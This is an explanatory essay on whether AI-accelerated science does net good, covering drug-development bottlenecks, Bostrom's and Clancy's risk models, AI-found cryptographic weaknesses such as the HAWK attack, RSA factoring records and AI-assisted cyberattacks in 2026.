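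These are average returns on past research, and ten times as much research would probably bring less per dollar. Jones and Summers think the return on extra research is also high, partly because nobody can tell in advance which projects will fail. Their data come from a period in which no invention caused a global catastrophe, so their calculation leaves out that risk.

### Amodei's compressed century

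Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worked in biology and neuroscience before he worked on AI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI will bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years of someone building what he calls powerful AI. This would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would direct whole research programmes, telling robots or technicians which experiments to do.

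Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools or methods, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

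The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because we know only in hindsight which odd feature of bacteria mattered. A researcher in 1990 would have had to pick it out from thousands. People who make several great discoveries may have better laboratories as well as better ideas. The point about independence is stronger, since it holds even if no single project goes faster.

Amodei accepts that much of biology will be hard to speed up. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, clean data are scarce, living things are hard to predict, and laws and habits delay the use of what works. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, though he is open to the idea of a thousand years' worth in five to ten years.

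He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him. If a fifth of patients die within a year, a trial needs about 200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that halves those deaths, and about 6,000 in each group for a drug that cuts them by a tenth.

But a better drug shortens recruitment more than the wait for results. It still takes a year to find out how many patients survive a year, and thousands of patients to find a rare side effect. Amodei's example of a fast trial is the covid vaccines, which he says took nine months to approve and should have taken about two. Those trials could produce results quickly because covid was spreading so fast that many volunteers who received a placebo soon caught it. Even if a drug prevented Alzheimer's disease perfectly in healthy sixty-year-olds, a trial could take a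 decade to show that it worked.

Amodei expects the compressed century to eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to 150. He points out that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 87% in a century, and the 95% reduction he thinks possible would take about 150 years. Life expectancy did nearly double in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died. As he acknowledges, doubling it again would require slowing ageing.

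Amodei repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2025, according to Data Phoenix's *AI Could Double the Human Lifespan in the Next 5 Years*. His later essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, keeps the same definition of powerful AI. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but in the later essay he imagines it appearing in about 2027 and says it could take considerably longer.

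One reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* asked why AI would stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains. Daron Acemoglu expects much less from AI, predicting that it will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) point out in *AI in Science* that his figure leaves out changes to science itself, because he thought such large advances unlikely within a decade.

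### From 12 years to 8.4

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the four years become 0.4 and the total falls from 12 years to 8.4. The drug arrives only about 1.4 times as fast. For stages that follow one another, the general formula is

speedup = (T₁ + T₂ + …) / (T₁/s₁ + T₂/s₂ + …)

where T is the time a stage takes now and s is how many times faster it becomes. Amdahl's law is the case in which only one part speeds up.

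| Discovery (years) | Trials and approval (years) | Total (years) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 10 |

Halving the length of trials would help as much as making discovery instantaneous. A 1.4-fold speedup would still do a lot of good. In the earlier example, bringing the treatment forward by 3.6 years would save nearly 1.1 million lives.

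The formula gives the wait for one drug, not the number of drugs that arrive each year. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's law: people can use a speedup to do more work in the same time. If companies tested ten times as many drugs at once, patients would still wait eight years for the first, but after that ten times as many could arrive each year. Amodei's forecast relies on this combination of a fixed delay and much more parallel work.

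Ten times as many trials would need ten times as many patients, doctors and clinics, and for a rare disease there may not be enough patients in the world. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI found better drug candidates and raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests using AI to reject weak candidates early and to search medical records for suitable patients, which would shorten recruitment.

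Much of the delay comes before any trial. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman points out that winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months and that breeding mice with the right genes takes many more months. He describes a start-up called Capable, which says that its laboratory can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. So people can pay to remove some bottlenecks, but a day's data from mice is far from enough to show that a drug is safe.

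Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence for each step of biomedical research in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They estimated that current AI could make research about twice as fast, and that future AI could make physical tasks up to 25 times faster and mental tasks up to 100 times faster. In one protein-engineering project, an automated system took six months, partly because of shipping delays. Such work usually takes six to twelve months, and the system's developers thought it could take one or two weeks if the system ran continuously.

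A tenfold speedup is doubtful even under the highest estimates. If mental work takes 40% of a project's time, physical work takes 40%, and the remaining 20% cannot be shortened, the whole project becomes about 4.5 times faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted eight senior researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments. The researchers thought large gains in writing and publishing papers were more plausible, but those gains would do little for patients.

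Laboratories can also move money from the tasks AI takes over to the ones it can't do. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), by Summers's co-author Benjamin Jones, allows for this in a model where the gain depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the other tasks limit progress. Suppose AI did half the tasks perfectly and at no cost. By Jones's formula, progress per dollar would be twice as fast as with people doing everything if no task could make up for another, and four times as fast if tasks could partly make up for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half). Tenfold progress would require AI to take over 90% of tasks in the first case and 68% in the second.

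### A drug, a screening trial and AlphaFold

Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that the work from discovery to a candidate ready for safety testing took 18 months, compared with at least five to six years by the usual route.

Insilico announced the candidate in February 2021. The first patient in its Phase 3 trial, the large final test, received the drug on 9 September 2026, according to the company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3…* (2026). The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

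On that schedule, testing and approval will have taken about nine years. AI would have cut the total from roughly 14.5 years to 10.5, again a speedup of about 1.4 times. This estimate covers only one drug and relies on the company's own figure for discovery time, and the trial could still fail. Four years is a long time for patients with this disease, many of whom die within five years of diagnosis.

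AI can also help without discovering anything. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, which matters wherever radiologists are scarce.

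The benefit to health is less certain. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may also grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, and finding them raises the detection rate without saving a life. It would take many more years to learn whether fewer women die.

The software can read an image in seconds, but the trial began in 2021 and these results came out in January 2026, because researchers had to wait to see which cancers the screening had missed. By then, the software being tested was nearly five years old. Faster AI development makes this problem worse, because hospitals have to choose between a version with good evidence and a newer one that may be better.

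AlphaFold has probably had little effect on drug approvals so far. Google DeepMind began releasing its predicted protein shapes widely in 2021. Trials and approval take eight years, so even a perfect drug designed from one of those shapes that summer would not reach patients until 2029. We therefore can't learn much about AlphaFold's value from approvals up to 2026. A protein's shape also helps chemists design a molecule that binds to it, but they can't learn from the shape whether blocking that protein will help a patient. This may be why Hill and Stein found no shift towards the newly predicted proteins in early drug development.

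### The interests of people now alive

Old and sick people have the most to lose from delay, because they may die before a treatment arrives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), comparing the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing.

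He considers only people who are alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy twenty-year-old's, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it would increase their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%.

Few people would take that gamble, and the 97% break-even risk depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom's other models include a discount rate of 3% a year, which would lower it to about 44%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33% even without discounting.

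The calculation also ignores how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the fraction of people who die. The same inequality would then favour killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% 1,400 years each, which almost everyone would consider monstrous. One could reply that a risk everyone shares equally is fairer than sacrificing some people for others, but then life expectancy alone can't settle whether to launch.

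Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk, because waiting gives people time to make AI safer. In his basic model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the current yearly death rate, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk that the launch kills everyone. If that risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when it starts at 20% and about nine years when it starts at 50%. In both cases the risk at launch is still about 19%.

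This model overstates the harm of waiting. To match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most deaths come late in life. With that rate in the formula, the launch should wait until the risk is about 6%, which takes about eleven years instead of eight months. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

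Someone who is eighty, ill or very poor has less to lose from a dangerous launch, and less time to wait for a safer one, than a healthy twenty-year-old does. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier date. He acknowledges that grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but adds that younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake.

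### When a small risk outweighs the benefit

Bostrom himself made the best-known case on the other side more than twenty years earlier. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts everyone who might ever live as well as those alive now. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. So he concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is far longer than any delay to a medicine.

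The two papers disagree mainly because they count different people. Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that anyone concerned only with existing people should put more weight on speed. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that it did not count future generations, and that counting them would matter for an overall verdict. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper defended the narrower view, arguing that voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

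But a small risk can outweigh a large benefit even if we count only people alive today. The treatment in the first example saves 1.5 million lives by arriving five years sooner. If speeding it up added a 1 in 5,500 chance of killing all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, the expected deaths would match the lives saved.

Most medical research, such as work on software that reads mammograms, carries no risk of human extinction, though research on how viruses spread might help someone create a pandemic. The argument about delay therefore most clearly supports faster grants, trials and approvals for ordinary treatments, which don't depend on building superintelligence. Faster progress on these treatments would also weaken the case for rushing superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if people expected medicine to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to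 wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them could still expect to be alive when it came.

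## Cryptography: whether defences can keep up with discovery

Cryptography is the mathematics of protecting information. An attacker can use a new discovery in this field at once, while everyone else may need years to install a defence. The danger can therefore come first, unlike in medicine, where slow trials delay a discovery's benefits. This makes cryptography the field where faster discovery seems most likely to outpace society's response.

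### Signatures and hard problems

A digital signature shows that a message came from a particular sender and that nobody has changed it. Browsers use signatures to check that a bank's website is genuine, and phones use them to check software updates. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. In a toy version of the widely used RSA system, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the signer raises it to the seventh power and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the third power and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

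A forger needs the private key, which is easy to calculate from the two prime numbers that multiply to make 33. Real RSA keys use numbers more than 600 digits long, and nobody has published a quick way to find their prime factors on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that no quick way exists, so people trust RSA mainly because decades of attempts to break it have failed. The cryptographer Matthew Green warned on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that only a handful of problems are suitable for this kind of cryptography, and too few people have studied even the old ones to rule out better attacks. A large quantum computer could factor RSA's numbers quickly, so governments are moving to "post-quantum" systems, many of which use problems about lattices, regular grids of points in very many dimensions.

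### Sixty hours against two years

HAWK was a proposed lattice-based, post-quantum signature scheme whose signatures were short and quick to check. In May 2026, after two years of expert review, the US standards agency NIST advanced it to the third round of its selection process (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, the company's Mythos Preview model found, developed and verified an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped it manage the project.

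The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. A key with *n* bits of strength takes about 2ⁿ steps to break, so halving the bits reduces the work to its square root. For HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version that the designers provided as a challenge, the attack reduced the work from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, or about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions were still far too strong to break in practice. The designers could have restored the lost strength by doubling the size of the keys, but this would have reduced the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. They withdrew it from the competition the next day.

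Comparing 60 hours with two years overstates the model's lead over people, because the model started from everything the reviewers had published. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, recalled three or four earlier attacks that came very close, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). His colleague Daan van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing. A person reached similar results later that week, though knowing that an attack existed may have helped. So AI probably brought the discovery forward by months rather than decades.

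### Why HAWK's designers could respond so quickly

Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, so they had at least four weeks to study it before the public announcement. That is still a very fast response. Nobody relied on HAWK, so there was no software to update and there were no customers to warn. The people who found the weakness wanted the designers to know about it. One small team could withdraw the scheme on its own, and NIST still had eight other candidates.

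The attack on HAWK was also easy to check, which helped. It recovered keys from the challenge version in a few hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the team withdrew HAWK after confirming the result. Mythos also improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. That attack is much too slow to run, so two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in a method the model had found in a week.

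Defenders also face false alarms. On 25 June another team posted a paper suggesting a much more damaging attack on HAWK. Markku-Juhani Saarinen of Tampere University recounts in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) that he spent about two days testing it with AI models and found that one of its assumptions failed. He published his analysis ten days after the original paper. Without such quick checks, people might replace sound systems because of mistaken papers, or ignore a correct paper because so many others had been wrong.

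### Replacing a system that people use

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Its 2022 plan allowed about thirteen years for the move to quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an unofficial monitoring website, reports that NIST plans to discourage the use of RSA from 2030 and disallow it from 2035.

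Even writing a standard is slow. By March 2025 NIST had chosen a backup encryption scheme called HQC, but Moody expected the final standard to take about two more years (*Ending of the 4th Round*, 2025). Engineers then have to build a new scheme into browsers, servers, bank cards and industrial equipment, and a connection can use it only when both ends support it.

A small case shows how a known weakness can stay in software for years. In March 1999 Netscape released a version of its browser that trusted a certificate authority (a body that vouches for websites) with a 512-bit RSA key. Researchers factored a number of that size later that year, but Netscape did not remove the key until 2002 (McPherrin, 2026, *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*). Anyone who factored the key could have made a fake website look genuine. People who kept the old browser remained exposed after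 2002.

Replacement also comes too late for messages that someone has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later. If a hospital's records have to stay private for 30 years and the hospital needs ten years to change its encryption, the old system has to resist attack for 40 years, because the last record sent under it will still be sensitive 30 years after the change.

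### What the factoring records mean for keys in use

In September 2026 people twice broke the record for factoring the large numbers on which RSA depends. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from an old public challenge. The previous record, a 250-digit number, had stood since 2020. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with Claude and idle graphics chips, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

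Accounts differ on whether AI helped with the first record. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that Lu had apparently not used AI, while kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* credited AI agents and graphics chips.

These records do not threaten RSA keys in normal use, which have at least 2,048 bits, compared with 896 for the larger record. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number with the best published method would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. If attackers' computing power doubled every year, closing that gap would take 35 years, unless someone found a better method. The site attributes the records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. The records show that an engineer with AI can now do work that recently took a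 specialist team.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

AI companies seem to have found new mathematics of some kind. On 2 December, US agencies announced that several companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged the owners of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography.

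Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so better programming would not fix them, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies told the government and kept their methods secret. Neither named the vulnerable systems, but Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

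This is a harder test than HAWK, because billions of people use these systems. So far the response has been faster than the official timetables. Both companies brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. That suggests some of the usual delay comes from low priority rather than technical difficulty. But an AI company can update its servers centrally and pay skilled engineers to do it, while a water company may have to send someone to every pumping station.

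Secrecy makes the response harder to organise. On 3 December, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, they would have had to be more cautious. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that organisations without solid information panic, which makes a major upgrade more expensive. Publishing the details would help them decide what to replace first, but it would also help attackers.

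The replacements might be weak too. In November Anthropic shared a quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind the new standards. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, using it against the actual standards would take far more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, designing systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly, and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics. If two schemes each had an independent 10% chance of failing by 2040, the chance of both failing would be 1%. But the failures might not be independent, since an AI that could break one scheme could perhaps break the other.

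### The attacks of autumn 2026

Most attackers do not need new mathematics. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

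Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the rate had risen about eightfold. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the number of reports does not show how many did or how much harm the breaches caused.

The British finding is more reassuring about defences than about the people who have to use them. Installing an update closes a security hole for good, however many times an AI agent tries it. But if an organisation's staff fall for one fraudulent email in a thousand, ten times as many emails will produce ten times as many break-ins. Cheaper attacks may also make targets of organisations that were not worth attacking before. These attacks succeed mainly because people have not adopted protections that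 already exist, so more discoveries about security would not help much by themselves.

### Discovery time, replacement time and who finds the weakness first

A simple model shows why the speed of discovery matters less than its ratio to the speed of replacement. Suppose attackers take *D* years to break each new scheme after people adopt it, and people then take *R* years to replace it. Over many cycles, the share of time that people spend relying on a broken scheme is

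exposure = R / (D + R)

If *D* is 40 years and *R* is 10 years, people are exposed 20% of the time. If discovery becomes ten times faster and replacement does not, *D* falls to four years and exposure rises to 71%. If replacement also becomes ten times faster, exposure returns to 20%. For HAWK, *R* was close to zero because nobody was using it.

In the model, every scheme eventually fails, and faster research makes it fail proportionally sooner. In reality, some schemes may rely on problems that are hard enough that ten times as much research would find no practical attack and would give people better reasons to trust those schemes. Green thinks this is an especially good time for AI to become skilled at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing which schemes to use next.

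Exposure also depends on who finds a weakness first. If defenders learn of it a year before attackers do, they can start replacing the scheme a year earlier. In the model, this helps most when replacement is quick. It removes all the exposure if replacement takes one year, but only lowers exposure from 71% to 69% if replacement takes ten years and attackers need four.

This affects whether AI companies should keep looking for such weaknesses. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has already made them stop this research and has proposed rules for future work. He thinks stopping is unwise and would not work. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise point out that other countries have laboratories too, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A halt could still make sense if attackers were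 more likely to steal a method from an American laboratory than to find it themselves. The companies have tightened security for that reason, but outsiders cannot easily judge whether it is good enough. If the companies finish their own migration by June 2027, a method has to stay secret for about seven months to protect their new traffic, compared with more than eight years for a government department that finishes in 2035.

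## Engineered pandemics: Clancy's estimate of when faster science does net harm

Nobody can undo a pandemic the way engineers can replace a broken code. Matt Clancy, an economist at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, has tried to calculate how great the danger from engineered viruses would have to be for faster science to do more harm than good.

### A year without science

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, compares a future in which science carries on as usual with one in which basic research stops for a year while companies keep developing technology from existing science. This pause is milder than the one Jones and Summers imagined, which stopped all research. It eventually makes people slightly poorer and their lives slightly shorter. But Clancy assumes that science will at some point let small groups, or even individuals, create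 pandemics deadlier than any in nature. He calls the period after that point the "time of perils", and the pause delays it by a year. That means one year less of danger, and one more year in which something else, such as better AI, might remove the danger first.

He introduces the trade-off with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils begins. Suppose everyone then has an extra chance *d* of dying in a pandemic each year. A year of science exposes the child to one more year of that risk. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2*d* lifetimes. In return, the grandchild's life is about 0.125% better because of higher income and 0.261% better because it is longer. The parent should prefer science to continue if

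2*d* < 0.125% + 0.261%

so the break-even risk is about 0.19% a year. Clancy's full model is much more complicated but gives a similar answer.

### The full model

The full model adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each future year:

total wellbeing = Σ pᵗ × nₜ × (2 + ln(yₜ / y₀))

Here nₜ is the number of people alive in year t, yₜ is their average income and y₀ is average income today. The logarithm means that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. The 2 is the value of a year of healthy life at today's income, so saving one year of life counts as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1% for a year.

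The factor p is the chance that the world gets through a year without changing so much that past trends no longer apply. Clancy sets it at 0.98. He at first leaves out outcomes after such a change because he cannot tell whether today's science would make them better or worse. The value of a year of science is the total with science minus the total with the pause.

| Input | Clancy's value | Basis |
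|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that past trends stop being a guide | 2% | forecasts of AI that transforms society (1.6%), other extinction risks (0.08%) and major breaks in economic growth (0.3%) |
| Income growth from science and technology | 1% a year, or 0.75% in the one year that the pause affects | productivity data, patents that cite research, and his own judgement |
| Share of gains in life expectancy due to science | 56% | studies of why child deaths have fallen, and his own judgement |
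| Delay before research helps the average person | 74 years | 20 years from discovery to technology, then 54 for it to spread around the world |
| Start of the time of perils | in 15 years | a forecasting tournament |

In Clancy's estimate, discounting weighs heavily against science because the benefits arrive later than the harms. Clancy assumes that a dangerous discovery threatens everyone as soon as someone can use it, because a pandemic crosses borders within weeks, whereas a typical useful technology takes decades to reach poor countries. At a discount rate of 2% a year, harm that begins in 15 years counts for 74% of its full value, while benefits that begin in 74 years count for only 22%.

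### What the forecasters expected

Clancy took his risk figures from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as biosecurity, nuclear weapons and AI. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of specialists and superforecasters, and finally debated them in mixed groups. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so they also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

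The two groups still disagreed after months of argument. According to the organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, as one of the researchers explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

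They disagreed even more about engineered viruses:

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| The same by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| The same by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| An engineered pathogen kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 0.85% | 4% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |

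To turn these forecasts into yearly risks, Clancy assumed that the danger would jump once, in about 2037 or 2038, and then stay constant. He also had to guess how many people a typical pandemic of each size would kill. By the superforecasters' figures, the time of perils adds 0.0021% to everyone's yearly risk of death, or about 170,000 expected deaths a year at today's population. By the experts' figures, it adds 0.0385%, or about 3.1 million expected deaths a year. The yearly risk of extinction is 0.00016% (1 in 625,000) by the superforecasters' figures and 0.02286% (1 in 4,375) by the experts', which is 143 times as high.

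The experts' numbers come from only 14 people, and Clancy says there is only weak evidence that either group expected a jump in risk. More than half of the experts' figure of 3.1 million deaths comes from the small chance that everyone dies at once. Most years in the time of perils would pass without any such deaths.

### If civilisation survives

Clancy first counts the deaths pandemics would cause, but not the loss of humanity's long-term future. He expresses the result as a multiple of the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A total of 69 means the average dollar spent on basic research does 69 times as much good as that gift.

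| Added yearly risk of death | Income | Health | Both together | Earlier danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 69 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 39 | 25 | 5 | −1 | 68 |
| 0.0385% (experts) | 39 | 23 | 4 | −18 | 48 |
| 0.1315% (break-even) | 37 | 20 | 4 | −61 | 0 |

The "both together" column accounts for people living their extra years at higher incomes. Even on the experts' forecasts, the danger cancels less than a third of the benefits. The harms would equal the benefits only if the added risk of death reached about 0.13% a year. At today's population, that is more than ten million deaths every year, about as many as covid caused in 2021.

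Clancy also built a simpler version of the model that can be solved by hand, in which a pause slows population growth forever. Science is worth far more in this version, at 239 times the gift on the experts' forecasts, but the break-even risk is similar, at 0.15%. The break-even risk is therefore more reliable than the estimate of science's value.

### If civilisation might not survive

A pandemic that killed everyone would also take away everything people might have done afterwards. To include this loss, Clancy subtracts another term:

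net value of a year of science = B − x × k × F

B is the benefit from the previous calculation and x is the yearly risk of extinction. F is the value of the future after the world has changed too much for past trends to apply. The factor k is the chance that people survive the time of perils long enough to reach that future:

k = (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − x))

It is over 0.9999 on the superforecasters' figures and about 0.99 on the experts', so it hardly affects the answer.

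Take the superforecasters' case. Science does 68 times as much good as the gift, and the world spends $357 billion a year on basic research. Giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 produces 1/50,000 of a unit of wellbeing, so

B = 68 × 357 billion / 50,000 ≈ 486 million units

The world's 8 billion people currently enjoy 2 units each per year, or 16 billion in total. A year of science is therefore worth about 0.0303 years of the world's wellbeing, or 11 days. Dividing 0.0303 by the extinction risk of 0.0000016 gives about 19,000, so a pause is better only if F is worth more than 19,000 years of the world's present wellbeing.

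With the experts' figures, B is about 0.0214, x is 0.0002286, and the threshold falls to 95 years. Many people who think humanity will probably last for centuries would then have to oppose faster science.

The same calculation gives a break-even extinction risk for any value placed on the future. Someone who values the future at 1,000 years of present wellbeing should want a pause if the yearly risk is above roughly 1 in 33,000. At 10,000 years, the break-even risk is about 1 in 330,000. Both figures lie between the two groups' forecasts, so whether this person should want a pause depends on which group they believe.

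Discounting the future avoids the problem only if the rate is fairly high. Suppose that after the change the population stays the same and science keeps raising incomes by 1% a year. With a discount rate of 1.1%, the lowest that US government guidance recommended in 2023 for very distant effects, the future is worth about 130 years of present wellbeing. At 0.2%, it is worth about 1,750 years. At either rate, pausing science is better under the experts' forecasts, while continuing it is better under the superforecasters'.

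### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates, partly because the people who best predicted others' forecasts tended to expect less danger. Among experts, the 20% who did best at this put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1.1%, while the 20% who did worst put it at 32%. Clancy takes this as a sign that the less worried participants understood their opponents' arguments better. But people with typical opinions may find it easier to guess what others think, even if those opinions are wrong.

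He also suspects that people who worry too much are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has no obvious effect on these disasters, so the gap probably reflects general pessimism or optimism. It does not show which group is closer to the truth. Clancy replies that superforecasters regularly find out when they have been too optimistic, whereas experts on rare disasters seldom find out that they have been too pessimistic. However, superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the next few years, and success on those is weak evidence of how well they judge a risk of 1 in 625,000.

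Experts' past forecasts add only a little more evidence. In a 2014 report, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one. But if attacks happen independently and 2.75 was the right average, the chance of one attack or none in a decade would be about one in four.

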